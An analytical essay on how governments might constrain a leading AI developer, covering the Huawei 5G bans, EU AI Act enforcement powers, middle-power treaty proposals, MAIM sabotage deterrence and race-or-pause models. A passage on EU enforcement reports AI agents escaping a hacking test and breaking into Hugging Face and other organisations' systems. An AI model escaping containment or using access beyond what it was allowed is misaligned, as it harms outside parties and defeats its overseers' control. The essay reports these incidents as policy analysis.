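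The leading company's closest rival is usually not far behind. In June 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 161.3, Anthropic's 161.0, Google's 155.1 and the best Chinese model 153.2. The top score had risen by about 11 points between August and April, so OpenAI led Anthropic by roughly a week's progress, well within the index's margin of error. If a coalition had shut OpenAI down, the American lead would hardly have changed, and if it had shut down Anthropic as well, Google would still have been ahead of the best Chinese model. A coalition would have to limit all the leading American companies at once, and the US government would see that as a limit on the United States.

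Limiting one company would matter more if its lead helped it pull further ahead, for example because its models had taken over much of its research. Its American rivals would then fall behind along with everyone else, and stopping it would give them all time to catch up. But the company might also keep its best models for its own research, so other governments could learn too late which company to stop.

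Rapid turnover does help governments that only want better treatment as customers. A government that refuses one company's model can buy another that is nearly as good, so it can punish a single supplier without losing much.

### Huawei's lead in 5G

The closest precedent is the campaign against Huawei, the Chinese company that by 2018 was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Many operators thought its equipment for 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, was both the best and the cheapest available. Western security officials worried that Beijing could order Huawei to spy through foreign networks or shut them down, because a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

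Australia acted first and alone in August 2018, when it barred 5G suppliers that were likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". This excluded Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE without naming them. Countries had previously kept risky suppliers out of the core of a network, where the most sensitive functions were, and let them supply the antennas and radios at the edge. Australia's signals intelligence agency concluded that 5G spread those functions too widely for this separation to work.

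Joint action was weaker. In May 2019 officials from 32 countries met in Prague and proposed that governments consider how far a foreign state could influence a supplier, but the proposals were not binding and named no company. The EU's 5G "toolbox" of January 2020 went further by recommending restrictions on high-risk suppliers, but each member state is responsible for its own national security, so each made its own decision. The measures were voluntary and governments applied them unevenly, according to TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’*.

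In January 2020 Britain let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its networks, despite strong American objections. But in July it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government expected its restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

The rest of Europe moved more slowly. By June 2023, ten of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict high-risk suppliers. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 that they would remove Huawei from the core of their networks by the end of 2026, but gave them until 2029 to replace Huawei's management software in the rest. Some countries had not removed the equipment by 2026 because replacing it was expensive, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s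 Huawei* (2026).

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making the toolbox compulsory. Once the EU had published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' key components. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that this could drain the money they needed for 5G and 6G. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily covered their statement sympathetically in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that EU governments then asked for a more flexible deadline. By the end of November they had reportedly also dropped the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Huawei could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity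 Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026). Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) points out that the power could have applied to any country outside the EU, so Europe has also given up a tool it might have used against the United States.

### What turned governments against Huawei?

The United States achieved less by trying to persuade allies to reject Huawei than by restricting the company's access to American technology. It warned allies that it might share less intelligence with them if they used Huawei, but Britain still admitted the company in January 2020. In May the United States barred chipmakers everywhere from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. British cybersecurity officials then said they could no longer vouch for Huawei's equipment, because the company would have to use unfamiliar parts. The prime minister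 also faced a revolt by his own MPs, so the chip rule was probably not the only reason Britain reversed its decision.

Little public evidence supported the security case against Huawei. A British centre that examined the company's software reported serious defects in 2019 but did not blame the Chinese state for them. The case rested mainly on what Beijing might order Huawei to do in future, which convinced governments that already distrusted China, while others could put off a decision. Governments that worry about an American AI company have better evidence that its home state may intervene, since they saw Washington cut off access to two models in June 2026.

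Countries could ban Huawei because Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland could supply everything it did. A ban was still expensive for countries that had already installed a lot of Huawei equipment, so they had the most reason to delay. Sweden's decision to exclude Huawei in October 2020 also hurt Ericsson, whose share of a large Chinese 5G contract fell the next year to about 2 percent, from 11 percent in an earlier round.

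The bans on Huawei moved business out of China to companies such as Ericsson and Nokia. A ban on OpenAI would mostly benefit Anthropic and Google, because the best substitutes for one American company's AI models come from other American companies. The bans also limited where Huawei could sell, but it remained the world's largest telecoms supplier. The American chip rule restricted the products it could make.

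### The European Union as a single regulator

The EU's AI Act avoids the main weakness of the 5G toolbox because it binds every member state. It applies to *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for these models, according to EP Think Tank (2026), the European Parliament's research service. A company therefore cannot look for a more lenient national regulator, and the EU can act without assembling a coalition.

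All providers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the following steps:

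1. It can request documents and other information, and fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can make any commitments the company offers legally binding.
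4. It can restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this before completing all four steps, since refusing access or ignoring a required change is itself grounds for a fine.

The process may be slow. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Office five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would stop a company from escaping a fine by delaying, but a case could easily outlast several generations of models.

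### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to some of the most advanced developers and covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

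The Commission then turned to a series of accidents at American companies. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before.

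In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

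In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined a company or restricted a model under these powers.

### Does the AI Act limit a lead?

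The AI Act mainly sets conditions for selling models in Europe. It does not limit how capable a model may be or how much computing power a company may use to train it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but companies do not need its approval to release them.

The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover the summer's accidents. A Commission official disagreed in part, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The Commission has a reasonable case, because the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to reduce risks from development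 as well as from use. If its view prevails, the Commission could influence how securely American companies test their models, but it still could not stop a company from training a better one and using it privately for research.

The penalties are better suited to changing a company's behaviour than to slowing it down. A company with annual sales of $50 billion would face a fine of at most $1.5 billion, which it could probably afford. A ban from the European market would hurt more, and a two-month ban would last longer than the median model stays at the top. But customers would mostly switch to another American company, so the ban would hurt the company far more than the United States.

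The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that qualified outside evaluators are scarce. It cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups asked the EU in an open letter to develop ways to verify companies' claims, including how much computing power they use. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission has started to build secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

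### Withholding models

A company that dislikes the Commission's conditions could refuse to sell its best model in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. Meta gave those models away, so withholding them lost it little revenue. A company that depends on paying customers would lose more. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there, then made several changes and restored it about four weeks later. OpenAI made those changes for access to one country, and the EU's economy is about eight times the size of Italy's.

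Turnover among the leading companies strengthens Europe's position, because a company that stayed out of the European market would lose customers there to a rival whose model was nearly as good. Europe loses this advantage if several companies leave together or if Washington orders them to. The Commission then has no power over their models, since it cannot restrict sales of a model that nobody sells in Europe. A company could also release its best model in Europe a few months late, which would lose it less business than leaving and would be harder to distinguish from ordinary caution.

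### Trade retaliation

The American government can also punish Europe for enforcing its rules. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned investigations to add to the tension. In September 2025, Trump threatened new tariffs the same day the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business.

So far such threats have not stopped the EU from imposing fines. In July 2026 it fined Google another €890 million under a different law, and in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its own services, as etailment reports. Canada gave in much faster when it faced a similar threat alone. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over its tax on digital services, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later. It gave in quickly both because it was alone and because it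 sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States.

Pressure may still have softened other parts of the AI Act. A package of amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. European companies had also asked for a delay, so Washington was not the only cause. The same package strengthened the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026). But recalling a leading American model would provoke Washington much more than anything the EU has done to Google, so the earlier fines are a poor guide to how Washington would respond.

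### Separate offers to member states

An American company or its government could offer individual EU members data centres or early access to a new model. Such offers cannot secure an exemption from the AI Act, because the Commission decides on enforcement without a vote of the governments. But they could persuade a government to lobby the Commission or seek changes in the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed strict obligations for general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, and the final Act was milder than the Parliament had wanted.

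Repealing the existing rules would be difficult because the Commission would have to propose it, and Parliament and at least 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population would have to agree. Four governments can block a new measure if they represent more than 35 percent of the population, as France, Germany, Italy and any fourth country would. The leader would therefore find it much easier to stop the EU from adding limits than to remove existing ones.

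The EU can likewise retaliate under its anti-coercion law only if a weighted majority of governments agrees that coercion has taken place. So if Washington answered a recall with tariffs, it might prevent EU retaliation by making private offers to a few large member states. The Commission would then have to choose between lifting the recall and leaving European exporters to face the tariffs.

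## Could a coalition stop the leader without its consent?

The European Commission can fine an American developer or keep its model out of Europe, but it cannot stop the developer from training a better one at home. Some researchers want middle powers to prevent every state, including the United States and China, from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Their plan relies mainly on trade. Others expect rival great powers to sabotage, or at least threaten to sabotage, any project that comes close to building it. Both depend on whether the leader believes the threats.

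### The case against siding with a superpower

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers what would happen if AI took over most of the research that improves AI. The leader's advantage would keep growing, and a race between the United States and China would end with one country winning a decisive strategic advantage, people losing control of the AI, or the country that was falling behind starting a war.

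A middle power could ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the *Vassal's Wager*. This works only if the superpower reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war on the way. If the chances of these three outcomes were 60, 80 and 80 percent, the strategy would have about a 38 percent chance of success. Even then, the middle power could do nothing if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

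These odds are a good reason to want the race stopped, but a weaker reason for any one country to stay neutral, because a great-power war or an uncontrolled AI would harm neutral countries too. If a government cannot affect the race, it may as well be on good terms with the likely winner. Western Europe sided with the United States during the American nuclear monopoly and kept its independence, although that monopoly lasted only four years.

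An example with invented numbers shows the difference between choosing alone and choosing together. A government values a halt to the race at 20. If a superpower wins safely, which has a 40 percent chance, its allies get 10 and outsiders get 5. Every other outcome is worth 0. Without a coalition, siding with the superpower is worth 4 and neutrality is worth 2. A coalition with a 30 percent chance of halting the race would be worth 7.4 to each member, assuming members are treated as outsiders if it fails, so the governments should form one if they decide together.

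However, the coalition might still have a 25 percent chance of forcing a halt without one government. Because a halt protects everyone, that government would then get 8 by siding with the superpower and only 7.4 by joining the coalition. The case against the wager works only if enough governments reject it at the same time, or if governments lose something by staying outside the coalition.

It also depends on AI taking over AI research. If progress stalls before then, the future will likely be much harder to predict, according to the paper, and siding with a superpower may turn out like an ordinary alliance.

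### An agreement among middle powers

In a follow-up paper, the same researchers propose an international agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. One of them, Miotti (2026), made the case to a wider public in June in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban.

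Members would accept limits on their own AI research and a system for checking one another. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop buying AI services from them. This would put a price on staying outside. If an outsider continued dangerous research, the members would respond in stages:

1. They would tighten their export controls.
2. They would impose sanctions on particular targets.
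3. They would embargo most trade.
4. They would cut all economic ties.

The agreement would say in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would impose the penalty at the same time. An outsider would then know what to expect, and the members would share the burden of any retaliation.

Members would also claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research, treating it as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This stretches the law a long way. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments think this covers an attack that is about to happen, but research is much further from an attack than that. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of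 a country that has not joined it, so Washington could treat a strike on an American data centre as an act of war.

The trade restrictions have better precedents. The plan cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids members to trade certain chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies feared losing those sales and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so in April 1997, days before it took effect. But the United States had helped negotiate the convention and was already destroying its chemical weapons. Trade pressure helped bring in a superpower that mostly wanted the ban, and it is harder to force one to give up a technology it is racing to build.

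### Who could activate the agreement?

The agreement would take effect once its signatories together had at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, a government could sign without entering a dispute with anyone, so it would not suffer for signing early. The table applies the rule to some likely members, using rounded 2025 estimates from the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations.

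| Member | Output ($ trillion) | Share of world output | Population (million) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 21.1 | 18.0% | 450 | 5.5% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.7% | 123 | 1.5% |
| Britain | 4.0 | 3.4% | 69 | 0.8% |
| Canada | 2.3 | 2.0% | 41 | 0.5% |
| **These four** | **31.7** | **27.1%** | **683** | **8.3%** |
| India | 4.1 | 3.5% | 1,464 | 17.8% |
| **All five** | **35.8** | **30.6%** | **2,147** | **26.1%** |

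The first four members pass the test on output but have less than half the population they need. Adjusting for differences in prices lowers their share of output to about 21 percent, which is still just enough. If India joins, the five pass both tests. India and the EU would pass even without the other three.

Without India, the four would need almost a billion more people. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could supply them, but only if every one of those countries signed, and Pakistan and Indonesia already belong to China's AI organisation. India is therefore close to indispensable, and both superpowers would know to court its government. But India is an unlikely founder, because Modi wants unrestricted access to advanced models and the agreement would make India stop buying them from the United States.

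Passing the tests for share of world output and population also gives a coalition little power over AI. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together interrupt the supply of advanced chips, but they have only about 7 percent of the world's output and 3 percent of its people. India and the EU together pass both tests, but the Netherlands is the only one of those four chip suppliers in that coalition. A large population might make a coalition look more legitimate, but it would not make an embargo more damaging.

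The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, used a more direct measure. It could take effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the restricted chemicals had ratified it. A similar rule for AI computing power would ensure that the agreement had weight from the start, but it would also give the United States a veto. The 20 percent rule avoids the veto by letting the agreement take effect before its members have the power to stop anyone.

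### Pressing members one by one

The main objection is that even if the coalition's members imposed penalties together, Washington could put pressure on them individually until they left. In 2024 the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and India bought about 45 percent of American goods exports, worth about 3 percent of American output. Canada's goods exports to the United States were worth about 18 percent of Canadian output. A joint embargo would seriously damage the American economy, but Washington could do much more damage to Canada's.

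The table also counts the EU as one member, which makes the coalition look stronger than it is. The EU can restrict some trade by a weighted majority of governments, but all 27 have to agree before it can impose sanctions. Washington could therefore block the EU's part in the second stage by winning over a single government.

When a critic raised this objection online, one of the researchers behind the plan called it a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. Such penalties might keep a member from leaving for a modest private offer, but they would work less well against strong pressure. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so the rest of the world could threaten at most the remaining quarter of them. The United States could also threaten to withdraw military protection from Japan, and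 no trade penalty would outweigh that.

Heavy penalties for leaving would also make governments more reluctant to join. A government that doubts it could withstand American pressure has more reason to stay out if the coalition would punish it for giving in later. The remaining members might not impose the penalty, because they would already be losing American trade and would lose more by cutting off a former partner.

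The researcher put more weight on conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to tempt away from the coalition if it believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence was a superpower dismantling its country. That is probably true, but the governments that lost access to American models in June 2026 asked for it back, and none is reported to have asked Washington to stop building the models.

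Economic pressure would also have to begin early. If leaders in Washington or Beijing thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous losses for a chance of total victory. According to the plan, even complete isolation might not be enough by then. The researcher argued that embargoes could at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

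### Would one superpower join against the other?

The plan's most hopeful idea is that a growing coalition could benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China, because each could badly weaken the other by joining. If China joined the five members in the table, the coalition would have about 47 percent of the world's output, compared with 26 percent for the United States. If the United States joined instead, the coalition would have 57 percent and China 17 percent.

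China would have more reason to join first because it is behind. It would give up a race it might expect to lose, and gain partners against the leader. But the Soviet Union proposed to ban atomic weapons in 1946 while building its own, so members would want to inspect Chinese data centres before relying on Chinese promises. China's entry might also frighten away India and Japan, and would let Washington present the coalition as a Chinese project.

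A coalition that stopped only the United States would work against its own purpose. A pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Using many of the strongest chokepoints would create this imbalance. For example, China already does without EUV machines, so a Dutch embargo on all countries would mostly hurt companies that supply the United States.

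### Starting with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues therefore begin with the two superpowers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction and that developers are not on track to make it safe. They estimate that even an agreement between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless the two countries also stopped everyone else. MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries would join later. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, could change the agreement.

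The draft would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The higher limit is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing AI, but states would restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made the rules harder to enforce. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

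Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join their proposed treaty. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that could not be persuaded would face sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version of the treaty, whose *Article XII* allows states to take "protective actions" against a project even in a country that has not signed. Except in emergencies, states would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

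The coalition would not need every country to sign. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China, if worried enough, could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work. This is plausible as long as training needs a lot of hardware. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about two years to reach the forbidden amount of computation. Leading developers use thousands of chips, and a country outside the coalition could not easily buy that many if the few suppliers refused to sell.

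The claim becomes weaker as developers find ways to train better models with less computing power. That is why the draft also restricts research, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre because a small group of researchers with a good idea would be easy to hide.

Incomplete membership also matters much more if the missing country is the leader. A coalition would lose very little without Brazil, but the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. The middle-power plan can use MIRI's rules for checking compliance, as its designers suggest, but those rules may not work with so much of the hardware outside them.

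Under MIRI's design, the United States and China would set the terms, and a middle power that refused them would face sanctions from both. The council could admit states with special leverage over AI, which might include the Netherlands or South Korea, but the design limits its size so that it can act quickly. A middle power might still accept these terms because it would be safer than in an uncontrolled race. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

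### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Another great power might try to stop the leader without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that no state can safely let a rival build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dictate to every other state. Either way, the other states have reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

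Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would not make an open bid for dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could start with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position, and they deny advocating attacks.

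Fear of a rival's new weapon can lead states to consider force without using it. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. Washington did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked, because its submarines and hidden missiles would survive to strike back, but sabotage might no longer work once a rival has superintelligence. A state therefore has to act earlier, while the danger is still a forecast and the rival can still claim to be doing ordinary research.

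Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM could be stable if states told one another how they would respond to each kind of provocation, built data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default. It argues that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and that states could deliberately increase both abilities.

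A coalition could stop the leader without its consent only if the leader left its most valuable projects open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their defences against each other's missiles. Forethought mentions the even stranger idea of putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space, so that other countries could hold Washington to its promises. But the two superpowers were roughly equal in 1972, and a state with a large lead in AI would have much less reason to expose itself.

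### What could go wrong with threats of sabotage?

Rivals first have to know how advanced a project is. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a more dangerous model or serving customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot count AI as they count missiles or planes, and that even the developers' own tests are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who was ahead even if they had the same evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to address this through spying and greater openness about data centres. Those measures should reveal very large training runs, but they might miss an improvement in methods that needed little extra hardware.

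States also need a clear red line. "An aggressive bid for dominance" is too vague, because a company can use the same computers to write advertising copy and to improve its next model. The line cannot be the pursuit of superintelligence, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that several large corporations are already pursuing it, and no state is known to have bombed them. Drawing the line at AI that carries out its own research would be more useful, but developers will probably approach that point gradually. They already rely heavily on AI to write code, and if each new model does slightly more of the research, no single step may seem to justify a war.

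Decision-makers have to understand the threat as well as believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already accept it, and that somebody always fails to get the word. President Kennedy made a similar remark during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory. A state that doesn't know about the red line could cross it by accident and regard the response as an unprovoked attack.

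Secrecy makes deterrence harder. A covert cyberattack can delay a project with little risk of war because the victim may blame a technical fault, but it cannot deter anyone who doesn't know what happened. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its systems had already been compromised, and both sides might then expect to win. An open attack would be a clearer warning, but it would be much harder for the victim's government to ignore.

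Once a state starts to sabotage its rival, it may not be able to keep the conflict limited. A published list of responses could reduce the danger, but the target decides for itself how serious an attack is. If an attack on a data centre also disabled a power grid, the target might think a wider war had begun. The state that is behind might also fear a surprise attack and put automated systems in charge of launching its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to allow retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead, as a precedent.

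Even a regime that avoided war might not last, because better chips and methods will let developers do more in smaller facilities, which are harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that, in the meantime, each state would want to build AI that strongly favoured its own side and monitored its rivals, and that such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves. However, the two writers acknowledge that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war. Their objections show that MAIM is dangerous, but a government would still have to compare its dangers with those of a race.

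Some experts, including Fearon, doubt that superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power could use countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Other analysts think spies would soon steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. If they are right, a rival has less to fear and its threat to sabotage the leader is less believable. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even mistaken fears can make a state quick to attack in a crisis. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. For now, any threat of sabotage would probably come mostly from China, against the United States.

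### Which threats would the leader believe?

A threat is believable if the state making it would rather carry it out than let the leader continue. In the simplest case, that means *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the action works, *H* is the harm it would prevent and *c* is what the state would lose by acting, including through retaliation. All three change as the lead grows. The numbers in the table are invented.

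| State of the lead | Chance of success | Harm prevented | Expected benefit | Cost | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 10 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Growing fast | 40% | 50 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Almost decisive | 10% | 100 | 10 | 30 | No |

Early on, the followers could probably slow the leader down, but they don't yet fear it enough to try. When the lead is nearly decisive, they have good reason to act, but they would probably fail and the leader could punish them severely. The period in between, when they might have both the motive and the means, could last for years or for a few months, and followers may not recognise it at the time.

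The middle powers' most believable threat would be to stop supplying chips, memory or machines, as long as partners shared the supplier's losses. But a cut-off could only delay the leader, which would keep its existing chips and build its own factories. The delay shrinks if followers wait. For example, if the leader's stock of chips doubles every year, an embargo that starts a year later leaves it with twice as many.

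A threat of complete economic isolation is much less believable, because the EU needs unanimity and Canada depends on American trade. Washington might find a narrow threat from a few committed suppliers more believable than a very large one from a coalition that could not carry it out.

Military threats from middle powers are weaker still. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, and Forethought thinks middle powers should keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack because it gives them leverage. That ability could deter an invasion, but it would be a poor way to stop research, because the red line would be unclear and carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Britain's position is especially awkward because its submarines carry missiles from a stock it shares with the United States.

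As the American lead grows, China's threats change differently from those of the middle powers. While the lead looks ordinary, China has good reason to compete rather than go to war. If it came to believe that the United States was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it would fear retaliation less, because it would expect to lose its security anyway. Its cost in the last row of the table might then fall from 30 to below 10, which would make the threat believable again. The danger of an attack would therefore be greatest just when the middle powers had lost most of their peaceful means of slowing the leader.

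## When would the leader accept a limit on its own lead?

In 1922 the United States accepted a limit on its navy mainly because Congress did not want to pay for more battleships. Cost is a weaker reason to stop in AI, where private investors pay for most of the work, but danger could be a stronger one. If rushing to build superintelligence could be disastrous for everyone, a leader might gain by slowing down even if it expected to win. Several researchers have recently modeled this argument mathematically and reached opposite conclusions.

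### Two states that race or pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

In their model, a leader and a follower each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races keeps developing AI with ordinary safety precautions, while a state that pauses takes as much care as it can. One of them eventually builds superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and everything else depends on four quantities:

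- The *capability gap* is how far ahead the leader is in computing power, research and wealth. It sets each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, is how much worse it is to lose than to win. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The *cost of uncontrolled AI*, *C*, is how bad a disaster would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states suffer it, whichever of them caused it.
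- *Technological uncertainty*, *σ*, is how unpredictable the race is. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one state always wins, so it works as doubt about which one.

If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with none if it pauses and still wins. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Median forecasts of human extinction are lower, at about 5 percent.

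### How bad would a disaster have to be?

Suppose a state expects its rival to pause. Racing would improve its chance of winning but add the risk of catastrophe. If *r* is that risk and *L* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it does better to pause when

*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *L* − 1

If two states are equal, *L* is 0.5. With a winner's advantage of 1, a risk of 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the middle term is 0.777 and the threshold is (1 / 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59. Racing against a paused rival would raise a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, but it isn't worthwhile if a disaster would be more than 1.59 times as bad as victory would be good.

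If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to 0.81, because a state that finds losing more tolerable has less reason to take the risk. The table also shows the higher threshold at which a state would pause even if its rival raced, and repeats the calculation for a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning.

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses, *W* = 1 | The same, *W* = 0.7 | Pauses even if the rival races, *W* = 1 | The same, *W* = 0.7 |
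|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.59 | 0.81 | 8.86 | 5.91 |
| Leader with a 90% chance | Any cost | Any cost | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Follower with a 10% chance | 3.66 | 2.26 | 16.76 | 11.43 |

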